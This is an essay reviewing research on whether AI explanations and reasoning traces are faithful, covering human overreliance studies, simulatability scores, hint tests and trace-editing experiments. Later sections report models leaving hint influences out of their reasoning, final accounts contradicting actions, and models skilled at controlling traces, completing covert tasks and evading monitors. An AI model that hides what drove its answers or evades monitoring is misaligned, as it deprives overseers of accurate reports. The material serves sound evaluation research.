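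Ahn and colleagues examined whether more extreme responses to the advice could explain this. With feedback, people overshot the AI's prediction 21.3% of the time, up from 8.5% without it, and moved away from the prediction 6.6% of the time, up from 3.2%. People who had done worse by following the AI gave its advice less weight when judging the next couple, and their errors then grew. Someone who reacts this strongly to one failure may abandon a model that usually predicts better than they do.

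Overshooting is probably a smaller part of the problem than the researchers suggest. They measured error as the distance between a prediction and the outcome, which was 100% if the couple had a second date and 0% if they didn't. If a couple's true chance is 70%, someone who answers 70% is off by 42 points on average, while someone who answers 100% is off by only 30. Moderate overshooting can therefore reduce this kind of error. In the study's results, accuracy kept improving until people moved their estimates about twice the distance to the AI's prediction.

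Outcomes may be more useful when they expose a consistent fault. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a bicycle-rental model on too little data, so it made odd predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. They told 42 people that the model was imperfect and showed them 16 cases with its predictions, charts of how it used each input, and the true number of rentals. The model did well on half of them and badly on the rest. On similar new cases without feedback, participants' estimates were off by an average of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model.

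People who could question a chat assistant did no better than people with a fixed list of questions and answers. Every participant saw the outcomes and the charts, so the study cannot separate the effect of either from that of common sense about cycling in bad weather. The study was also a small pilot for a larger experiment.

Telling people about a model's limits takes much less effort than showing them outcomes. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 British adults to rate an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. One group learned beforehand that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the output even though the lesion was the same. Surprisingly, on a scale of 0 to 100, this group rated its trust in individual predictions about six points higher than the group given the least information.

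The warning may have made the system seem honest, but it came with examples and other information, and participants who saw the examples without the warning did not differ significantly from those who saw both. The effects on calibration were inconsistent. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were correct.

### Testing by people who build models

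In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues found that even data scientists often trusted charts of a model's behaviour too much and misused them. The researchers observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197. The participants used the charts to look for common problems in data and models, but few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues showed people image classifiers' labels and feature attributions and asked them to judge whether the classifiers were fit for use. People failed to identify faulty classifiers from the attributions and relied mainly on the labels.

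That is sensible when the labels are visibly wrong, but it won't reveal a flaw like the one in the husky study. The students noticed that flaw with the help of explanations, but the researchers had chosen ten pictures that made it easy to see. People who test a model on their own have to find such pictures.

### Why people's own tests can mislead them

Many people hardly test a model. In the bird experiment, participants tried new patches only about twice per photograph, although most were specialists using a tool built for the purpose. More than half of the Blackjack players who could change a concept never did. Before their main experiment, Liu and colleagues watched 15 people try their tasks and found that they either ignored the control panel or played with it excessively. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

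A few tests can easily give the wrong impression. A model that is right only 60% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of getting at least eight of ten cases right. Someone who saw only that run could reasonably think the model is much more accurate than it is.

Which cases people test matters as well as how many. In a 1987 paper, the psychologists Klayman and Ha described a "positive test strategy", in which people test an idea on cases where they expect it to hold. They argued that this is often a reasonable way to find mistakes, but fails when the true rule is broader than the one a person has in mind.

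Suppose the doctor believes that her model diagnoses heart disease in men over 65, when it actually does so in all men over 50. She tests the model on two men, aged 70 and 75, and it diagnoses both. She then tests it on a man aged 45, as the counterfactual explanation suggested, and it clears him.

| Age she tries | What her rule predicts | What the model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Heart disease | Heart disease |
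| 70 | Heart disease | Heart disease |
| 45 | No heart disease | No heart disease |
| 55 | No heart disease | Heart disease |

The first three tests fit her rule, and she could test dozens of men over 65 without finding her mistake. Only a man between 50 and 65 would reveal it. She is unlikely to try one unless she asks what else could explain the results so far.

People may also mistake a responsive interface for a reliable model. A slider that immediately produces a new diagnosis shows that the software works and that the model uses the input, but not that the model uses it correctly. This confusion would explain why people found the control panel useful although it did not help them, and perhaps why overreliance grew when a language model answered their questions about loans.

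A sensible explanation can make people less inclined to test a model. In an early study, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) showed 17 students a program learning to sort tiny black-and-white images. The students saw the same predictions three times: without explanations, with explanations that eventually highlighted the right pixels, and with explanations that never did.

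| | No explanations | Right pixels | Wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed it had learned the correct rule | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Wanted to check ten more images | 82% | 71% | 41% |

The fall from 82% to 71% represents a change of only two students, so it could easily be chance. The fall was larger when the explanations were bad, presumably because most students had already decided that the program had failed. In both cases, the students had seen only five rounds of learning.

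### Predicting the output before seeing it

In a better test, someone else would give the doctor several new patient records, and she would write down what she thinks the model will output for each. Then she would see the outputs and count her mistakes. If she had written "no heart disease" for the man of 55, she couldn't decide afterwards that she had expected the opposite.

A user who tests an explanation by predicting the model's outputs should compare her score with what she could get by guessing. If the model outputs "heart disease" for 80% of the records, she can score 80% by always giving that answer. With an equal mix of the two outputs, the same strategy would score 50%. The records should also include cases where her explanation and a plausible alternative predict different outputs, and predicting first won't help much if she does it only for men over 65.

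In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI. One group saw which ranges of values, for details such as floor area, would have changed the AI's estimate. Other groups saw single counterfactuals, scores for the importance of each detail, or no explanation. When participants later chose between the AI's estimate and their own with full information about the house, those who had seen the ranges picked the AI's estimate significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation.

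The researchers also asked participants to predict the AI's estimates for houses where these had not been shown. No group did significantly better than any other. Röber and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the ranges improved understanding of the model, because people who saw them made better price estimates when the AI's estimate was on the screen. That result may show that the ranges helped people use the AI's estimate, but in the more direct test of understanding there was no sign that they helped people predict it. Relying on the AI more could still have been wise, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves.

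The bicycle study used a similar test after people had learned about the model. They answered 48% of multiple-choice questions about its behaviour correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing. On questions about where it went badly wrong, they scored only 33%, compared with 17% from guessing. A hospital would want to know how limited its doctors' knowledge of a model's faults was before relying on them to catch its mistakes.

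In a related method, people give their own answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which designs of this kind reduced overreliance. But the participants in the loan study also decided alone first, and they still relied on the AI too much. A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis first tests her view of the patient against the model's, but to find out whether she understands the model, she has to predict its output.

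There is good evidence that prediction tests can expose poor understanding, but little evidence that taking one improves people's later decisions. The nearest support comes from the experiment on zips and can openers, in which people rated their own understanding lower after explaining the devices. None of these studies tested the effect on decisions directly. A direct trial would randomly assign doctors either to predict a model's outputs before seeing them or to change records as they liked, then compare how many of the model's wrong diagnoses each group accepted.

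## Testing an explanation by changing the input

When a doctor predicts a model's outputs for new patients, she tests her own understanding of the model. Researchers can test an explanation the same way, by comparing how well someone predicts the outputs with and without it. Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation makes a model's answers to similar inputs easier to predict. If age determined the output for the 68-year-old man, an observer who knows this should be better at predicting the output for a similar man of 45. The test doesn't require anyone to judge whether the explanation sounds right or to have access to the model's internals.

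### From one patient to a score

With the heart disease example, the test goes like this:

1. The model reads the 68-year-old's record. It outputs "heart disease" and explains that his age determined the prediction.
2. The researchers choose a second record that differs in one or two details, such as that of a man in his forties with the same chest pain, blood pressure and cholesterol.
3. An observer sees both records and the model's output for the first, and predicts its output for the second. Since the records are so similar, she predicts "heart disease".
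4. She reads the explanation and predicts again. Because it names age as the deciding factor, she switches to "no heart disease".
5. The model reads the second record. If it outputs "no heart disease", the explanation has corrected her prediction. If it outputs "heart disease", the explanation has spoiled a prediction that was right.

Researchers repeat this with many pairs of records. A model's simulatability is how well an observer can predict its answers, and the simulatability gain is the observer's accuracy with explanations minus the accuracy without them. The subtraction removes what the observer could have guessed anyway, by noticing that the two patients are similar or by knowing how language models tend to answer medical questions.

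A good guesser also leaves the explanation less room to help. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. The normalised gain is (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of her errors. A score of 1 would mean her predictions were perfect with the explanations, and a negative score would mean the explanations made her predictions worse.

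The score is a net figure. In 100 predictions, the explanations might have corrected 9 mistakes and caused none, or corrected 15 and caused 6. Both give 0.30, but a hospital should worry more about the second case.

### What the explanations add

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of inputs. They used 1,000 pairs from each of seven sets of questions with two possible answers. Three sets were medical, three concerned people's incomes, jobs and banking, and one consisted of dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five language models acted as observers.

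Every model's explanations raised the observers' average accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11% to 37%). For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%.

The observers expected the model to change its answer too often, and much of the improvement came from reducing this error. When the answer stayed the same, the observer Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% of the time with it. The explanation might have helped even if it doesn't describe how the model works, since any text that argues for the first answer might lead an observer to expect the same answer again.

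To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, while Claude's focused on her salary and position, which were low for her age and degree. The researchers then changed her record to show three to five years at the company and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 switched to predicting that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when they read its own explanation and incorrectly when they read the other model's.

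That example is unusually clear. The averages are much closer together:

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation | Advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every family, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to how they reach their answers. But the advantage is small. For an observer who starts at 70% accuracy, a normalised gain of 4.3 points means 1.3 more correct predictions per 100.

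The substitute explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the model in question. They probably helped because different language models weigh the same details in similar ways, and because an explanation reminds the observer of relevant facts about medicine or salaries. General knowledge clearly matters a lot in this task, since the best observer without explanations, Gemini 3 Flash, was right more often (79.4%) than Qwen3-32B was with them (76.9%). A gain of 35% therefore does not mean that an explanation is 35% faithful. The comparison with other models' explanations is better evidence of faithfulness, and it supports a much weaker claim.

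Being able to predict a model's answers is also different from knowing when they are right. None of the models was right about more than 61% of the patients in the heart disease data, so even a doctor who could predict one of them perfectly would often be predicting a wrong diagnosis. Explanations improved observers' accuracy in predicting a model by 11.9 points when it had reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when it had reported low confidence. Yet the high-confidence answers were right 57% of the time, compared with 68% for the much rarer low-confidence answers.

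### People as observers

An explanation may be more useful to a program than to a person. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with 28 volunteers, using answers and explanations from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The questions were general-knowledge puzzles such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Volunteers saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question, first without the explanation and then with it.

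Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With 700 predictions at each stage, the improvement amounts to 14 more correct predictions, a normalised gain of about 5%. Some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the same question twice. Even so, confidence rose a lot for such a small improvement in accuracy. The result resembles that of the visual puzzle experiment, in which explanations made people surer of their answers but no more accurate.

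Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations consistently help both people and language models predict a model's behaviour, but their evidence is much stronger for language models. A weaker observer model gained about 30 points, and a stronger one about 15. These models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also judged, the language model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human observers, at least on these questions. The results from Mayne and colleagues can still show that an explanation contains useful information, but they don't establish that a doctor could use it.

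The volunteers' comments suggest why the benefit was uneven. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but were little use when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't covered. One volunteer said the explanation relied on all the conditions aligning, and was unsure what the model would answer after one changed. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. In Hong and Roth's example, a volunteer noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous.

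### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened with 15.1% of the explanations from the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% of those from GPT-5.2 and 5.8% of those from Gemini 3 Flash. The label is slightly too strong, because some of the observers may have predicted wrongly even without the explanation.

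In the most striking case, the explanation was clearly misleading. The scenario involved a self-driving car that could either continue into a concrete barrier, killing its four passengers, or swerve and kill four people crossing on a red signal. Both groups had the same mix of occupations. The researchers swapped the groups' genders and asked the model again.

| | Carrying on kills | Swerving kills | The model chose to |
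|---|---|---|---|
| Original dilemma | Four men in the car | Four women crossing | Carry on |
| Genders swapped | Four women in the car | Four men crossing | Swerve |

GPT-5.2 explained its first choice by saying that staying on the current path is generally better than swerving into people. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited a principle against actively causing harm. After the swap, both models swerved, although neither reason has anything to do with gender. Anyone who took the explanations at face value would have expected both to stay on course.

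The men die in both versions, which fits a preference for sparing women. One pair of answers can't establish this, especially since each model answered each version only once and might have answered differently on another try. However, randomness doesn't explain most of the failures in the study. The researchers repeatedly asked two of the smaller models the questions and calculated the best score a perfect observer could achieve despite the models' inconsistency. Those best scores were 78% and 91%, while the models' actual normalised gains were about 35%.

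An explanation can also mislead by omission, as one did when law students judged the bail model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000 a year in 1994. Its long explanation covered her occupation, hours, age and education, and even the gap between men's and women's pay, but not her race or marital status. Yet the model predicted that a black, divorced woman with the same job and education earned less. Because the researchers changed race and marital status together, we can't tell from this example which one mattered.

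In the income data, highly misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. For breast cancer patients, a difference in radiotherapy made such explanations 1.83 times as likely. This pattern points away from the idea, suggested by cases like those above, that models disguise their prejudices. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly struggle to describe how they use complicated, relevant details. That matters to a doctor too, since she is most likely to ask about those details.

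The normalised gain varied widely between subjects. Across all the models, it was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30%, which means its explanations made the observers' predictions worse. A developer could truthfully report that this model's explanations remove about a third of observers' errors overall, even though a customer who used it for ethical questions would be worse off for reading them. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst cases.

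### Choosing which inputs to change

A researcher who tests an explanation has to choose which other inputs to try, and this choice affects the result. Hong and Roth compared seven ways of writing a follow-up question, with 100 human predictions for each.

| How the follow-up question was made | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
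| Replacing a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Reversing an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changing a word of quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

The differences in gain are small enough to be chance, but the differences in difficulty are too large for that. They limit how much an explanation can help, because people already do well when the follow-up is nearly the same question by guessing that the answer will be the same.

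Some earlier methods inserted random words into the input, which often changed nothing of interest. Others changed one feature at a time and created impossible cases. Mayne and colleagues show that one such method turns a breast cancer patient in her sixties into a woman in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later. A model's output for her would be hard to interpret because no such patient could exist.

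A changed input can also differ too much from the original for the explanation to help an observer predict the model's answer. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is perfectly faithful, an observer can't predict the answer without knowing what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. In line with this, the gain for Qwen3-32B fell as the researchers let the two records differ in more details, up to five.

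Their solution was to use real records that differed in at most two details. This keeps the cases plausible, but it has a drawback that they don't discuss. Race and postcode usually change together in real data, so an explanation that names only postcode can predict the model's output well even if the model uses race, much as the misleading explanations of the bail model did. To separate the effects of race and postcode, a researcher needs unusual or invented people in whom the two don't match in the usual way. Such cases are a better test of what the model used, although realistic inputs are better for testing whether an explanation will be useful for typical patients.

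The method also works best on short records and questions with two possible answers. When Mayne and colleagues tried it on written questions about social stereotypes, the normalised gain was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. They describe extending the method to free-form writing as an open problem, and much of what people ask chatbots for is free-form writing.

### Planting a hint

A hint test adds a hint to the input and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) uses a version in which a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a cue such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the professor's opinion.

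acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention it. Newer models trained specifically to reason at length before answering often leave out such influences too.

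In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of these newer models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Young then used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Excluding one kind of hint that only reordered the options, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times across 498 questions. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the models' size.

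These rates depend heavily on the method used to identify acknowledgements. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning had relied on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words, and a panel of three language models judged the cases where it found none.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
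|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

A model can mention a professor in its reasoning without relying on the professor's opinion, which may explain the 43-point gap in the second row. Even the ranking of the models changes with the method. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came seventh by one method and first by the other.

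DeepSeek-R1 has therefore received at least four different scores: 39% from Chen, Benton and colleagues, 59% from Chua and Evans, and 74.8% and 94.8% from Young's two methods. Young suggests that the hints in the 2026 study were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the criteria were broader. An acknowledgement rate is hard to interpret without the wording of the hint and the rule for judging the reasoning. The rates also include some noise, because a model may switch to the hinted answer by chance on a hard question, and the test would then count not mentioning the hint as unfaithful.

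Results also depend on whether researchers examine the reasoning trace or the final answer. In Young's study, a rough keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces and 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, although a short final answer may simply leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a reader who sees only the answer is less likely to learn about the hint. But traces aren't always more informative. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for users helped observers more than the traces did. The traces were about five times as long, and the model had not been asked to pick out the important details.

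Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests become less informative as models improve. A model that ignores every hint never changes its answer in response to one, so there is nothing to score, yet it might still misdescribe how it uses a patient's age. Young's results suggest that not all models have reached this point. The open models followed the hints in 20% to 45% of cases on average, though the hints were unusually explicit. Prediction tests avoid the problem because even an excellent diagnostic model has to give different outputs for sick and healthy patients.

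A good score on a hint test is also narrow evidence. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. If acknowledgement varies that much between kinds of hint, extending the result to chest pain or cholesterol is hard to justify.

### What developers report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. In the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, Anthropic wrote that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists no such evaluation in its table of contents.

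It does report some related measurements. On a set of tasks shared with earlier models, a classifier flagged 0.18% of training episodes as ones where the model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. Researchers can check statements about actions against a log, but no such log exists for the reasons behind a diagnosis. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning trace and at completing covert tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

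OpenAI's alignment blog describes faithfulness as too strict a requirement and difficult or impossible to measure, so OpenAI concentrates instead on monitorability, which is roughly whether someone reading the trace can follow what the model is doing. A trace that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 is not completely faithful, but a reader who knows arithmetic can still follow it. Monitorability is a sensible standard for catching a coding agent that is about to delete files. It is less satisfactory for a doctor who wants to know whether age or chest pain determined the output and can't fill in the missing step herself.

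The trend is unfavourable even by this looser standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model is better at controlling its reasoning trace and less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows more about what the model can do than about what it usually does. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

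## Testing an explanation by changing the reasoning or the model

Researchers can test an explanation by changing only the patient's record. If they can also edit the model's reasoning trace or its internal workings, they can test claims that changing the record can't settle, such as whether the diagnosis depended on a particular step of the trace. Tests that edit the trace or the model need more access than most hospitals have, and their results can be misleading in ways that are hard to notice.

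### Scrambling the model

The experiment with randomised networks that Leavitt and Morcos cited comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The researchers scrambled a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and checked whether its saliency maps changed. Suppose a map highlights the same part of a chest X-ray whether the network has learned to find pneumonia or contains only random numbers. The map can then reflect only the X-ray and the network's basic design, because scrambling destroyed everything the network had learned. This is true even if the map happens to mark the diseased part of the lung.

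One of their experiments used Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. The plainest maps, which show how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output, changed a lot. So did maps from GradCAM, a method that marks broad regions. Guided Backprop failed the test because its maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. It starts from the same pixel calculation as the plainest maps but discards negative values as it works back through the network, which makes the pictures look cleaner. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM, also failed.

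Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. It multiplies its pixel scores by the picture itself, so the outline of a photographed bird stayed visible after several stages of scrambling the model. But the pattern of scores for and against the output no longer resembled the original, a change that someone looking at the maps could easily have missed.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training pictures but does no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop's map for a handwritten zero changed somewhat but still covered most of the digit and looked sensible.

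Later researchers found that the test can be unfair to some methods and too easy for others. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a good map might highlight it whether or not the network had been trained. They built a task in which each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backprop passed because it highlighted only the relevant photograph when the network had learned the task, and both when it hadn't. The plain pixel maps also passed, and Yona and Greenfeld worried that the test was too weak to tell methods apart.

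Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a completely useless map can get an excellent score. A common measure of similarity between two maps includes this term, where c is a small constant:

(2 × covariance of the maps + c) ÷ (variance of the first map + variance of the second map + c)

A method that produces random noise passes the scrambling test easily, because its maps before and after scrambling have a covariance, and therefore a similarity, of about zero. Critics of the test also argued that faithful maps should keep some of their features when researchers scramble only the upper layers. For example, if the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't respond to it. That is a good objection to scores from partial scrambling, but it doesn't explain why Guided Backprop's maps stayed similar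 when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled every layer.

The logic of the original test still holds, because a map that never depends on a network's weights can't show what the network learned. The criticism shows that researchers need to try more than one task before they reject a method, and that passing the test is only weak evidence in a method's favor.

### Editing the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is easier to edit than a network's weights. Suppose the doctor's model writes that the man is 68, that risk rises with age, and that his chest pain is typical of heart disease, and then outputs "heart disease". Researchers can edit the trace in several ways:

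- They can cut it off after the first sentence. If the model gives the same answer, it didn't need the rest.
- They can corrupt a step by changing "68" to "38". If the answer depended on that step, it may change.
- They can paraphrase the trace without altering its meaning. The answer should stay the same, and if it doesn't, something other than the meaning of the words is affecting it.

Lanham and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023 and found that models could reach the same answer after researchers had cut short or corrupted the models' reasoning. More recent work has tried to establish when this happens.

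In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted one error into a model's reasoning on questions it had answered correctly, deleted everything after the error, and let the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often it followed the error, with its ordinary accuracy on those questions in brackets.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
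|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors in their written reasoning more often on harder questions. On easy ones, damaging the reasoning made little difference to their answers. DeepSeek's model, which has special training in reasoning, followed fewer errors and fits this pattern less well.

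The rows are not fully comparable, because the maths problems contained wrong numbers and the others contained misleading sentences. But when Jia and Mu put wrong numbers into hard arithmetic problems, Gemma followed 64.5% of them. Among exam subjects, which all had the same format, the share it followed ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for questions on global facts. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the variation they could explain to difficulty. That claim seems too strong, since Gemma followed misleading sentences in the same hard arithmetic problems only 18.6% of the time.

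The scoring method also affected the size of the trend. With automatic scoring, the model followed the error in 44% of the hard reasoning cases, but people who checked a random sample put the figure at 24%. They put it at 15% for exam questions and 0% for school maths, so the order of the three task types stayed the same.

A trace can be decorative in this sense and still be accurate. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 won't be misled by an error in her notes, and the notes may still describe what she did. Jia and Mu accept that their test measures only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the computation inside the model.

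These results suggest that the trace tells the doctor most about difficult patients, because the answer is more likely to depend on it in those cases. A mistake in the trace is also most likely to end up in the diagnosis for those patients. However, the three models are far smaller than the best ones available in 2026, and a case that is hard for them may be easy for a larger model.

### Removing one step at a time

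Larger models appear in Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, which reports tests of 16 of them. The researchers deleted one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and counted how often the answer changed, a figure they call necessity. They also presented each sentence alone and counted how often the model still gave its original answer, which they call sufficiency. Their overall score combines the two:

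score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

| | Film reviews: necessity | Film reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty sort these results into three kinds. They call reasoning genuine when it improves accuracy and single steps matter, as they report for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They call it decorative when it doesn't improve accuracy and single steps don't matter, and scaffolding when it improves accuracy but single steps rarely matter. For example, Kimi solved 2% of the maths problems without written reasoning and 96% with it, yet deleting any one step almost never changed its answer. A user could trust such answers more because of the reasoning,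 without being able to point to a step that mattered.

Low necessity is weaker evidence that reasoning steps are decorative than Basu and Chakraborty suggest. If the trace mentions both the man's age and his chest pain, and either would be enough for the diagnosis, then neither step is necessary, because deleting one leaves the other. The model may still have used both. Basu and Chakraborty reply that GPT-5.4's figure of 0.1% would imply an absurd number of independent routes to the answer, at least 1,000. But their formula makes 1,000 the maximum, and two routes would be enough to explain why single deletions had no effect.

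The figures for o4-mini are also suspicious. A film review is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed at random would match its original answer about half the time. When o4-mini could see only one step, it matched its original answer 1.6% of the time. Unless it consistently switched to the opposite verdict, it must often have given no usable answer. In that case, part of its high score comes from the edit disrupting the model, and that part is not evidence that it reasons step by step.

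Basu and Chakraborty attribute the differences between models to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful reasoning. Their evidence includes a reasoning version of Grok-4, which scored badly and which they classify as lacking this training. They concede that its developer, xAI, has not disclosed how it trained the model and that they classified it by its behaviour, so its low score can't independently support their explanation.

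### Replacing the reasoning with filler

An edit can change an answer merely by leaving the model with an odd-looking trace. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, included a control for this. Their model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. The researchers compared its decisions after its full reasoning with its decisions after two kinds of edit:

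| Edit to the reasoning | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Cut off halfway | 27.7% |
| Neutral filler of matching length | 40.3% |

The filler control changed even more decisions than the 27.7% changed by the edit to the second half of the reasoning, although filler contains nothing about the conversation. The 27.7% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of decisions that depended on that half. Because filler removes the content of the reasoning as well as disrupting its form, the direction of the changes also matters. Nearly all went from silence to speaking, which is also what the model did when the researchers turned its reasoning off. This suggests that both edits partly took the model out of its reasoning mode.

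The content of the reasoning still had some effect, which Mendi and Bent call modest. Decisions stayed the same 12.6 percentage points more often with the first half of the real reasoning than with filler, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

They also tried training the model to depend on its reasoning by giving it extra reward when cutting the reasoning short would have changed a correct decision. This did not make the reasoning more faithful by their other measures. A model can get that reward if its decision depends on having some text in the right place, regardless of its content.

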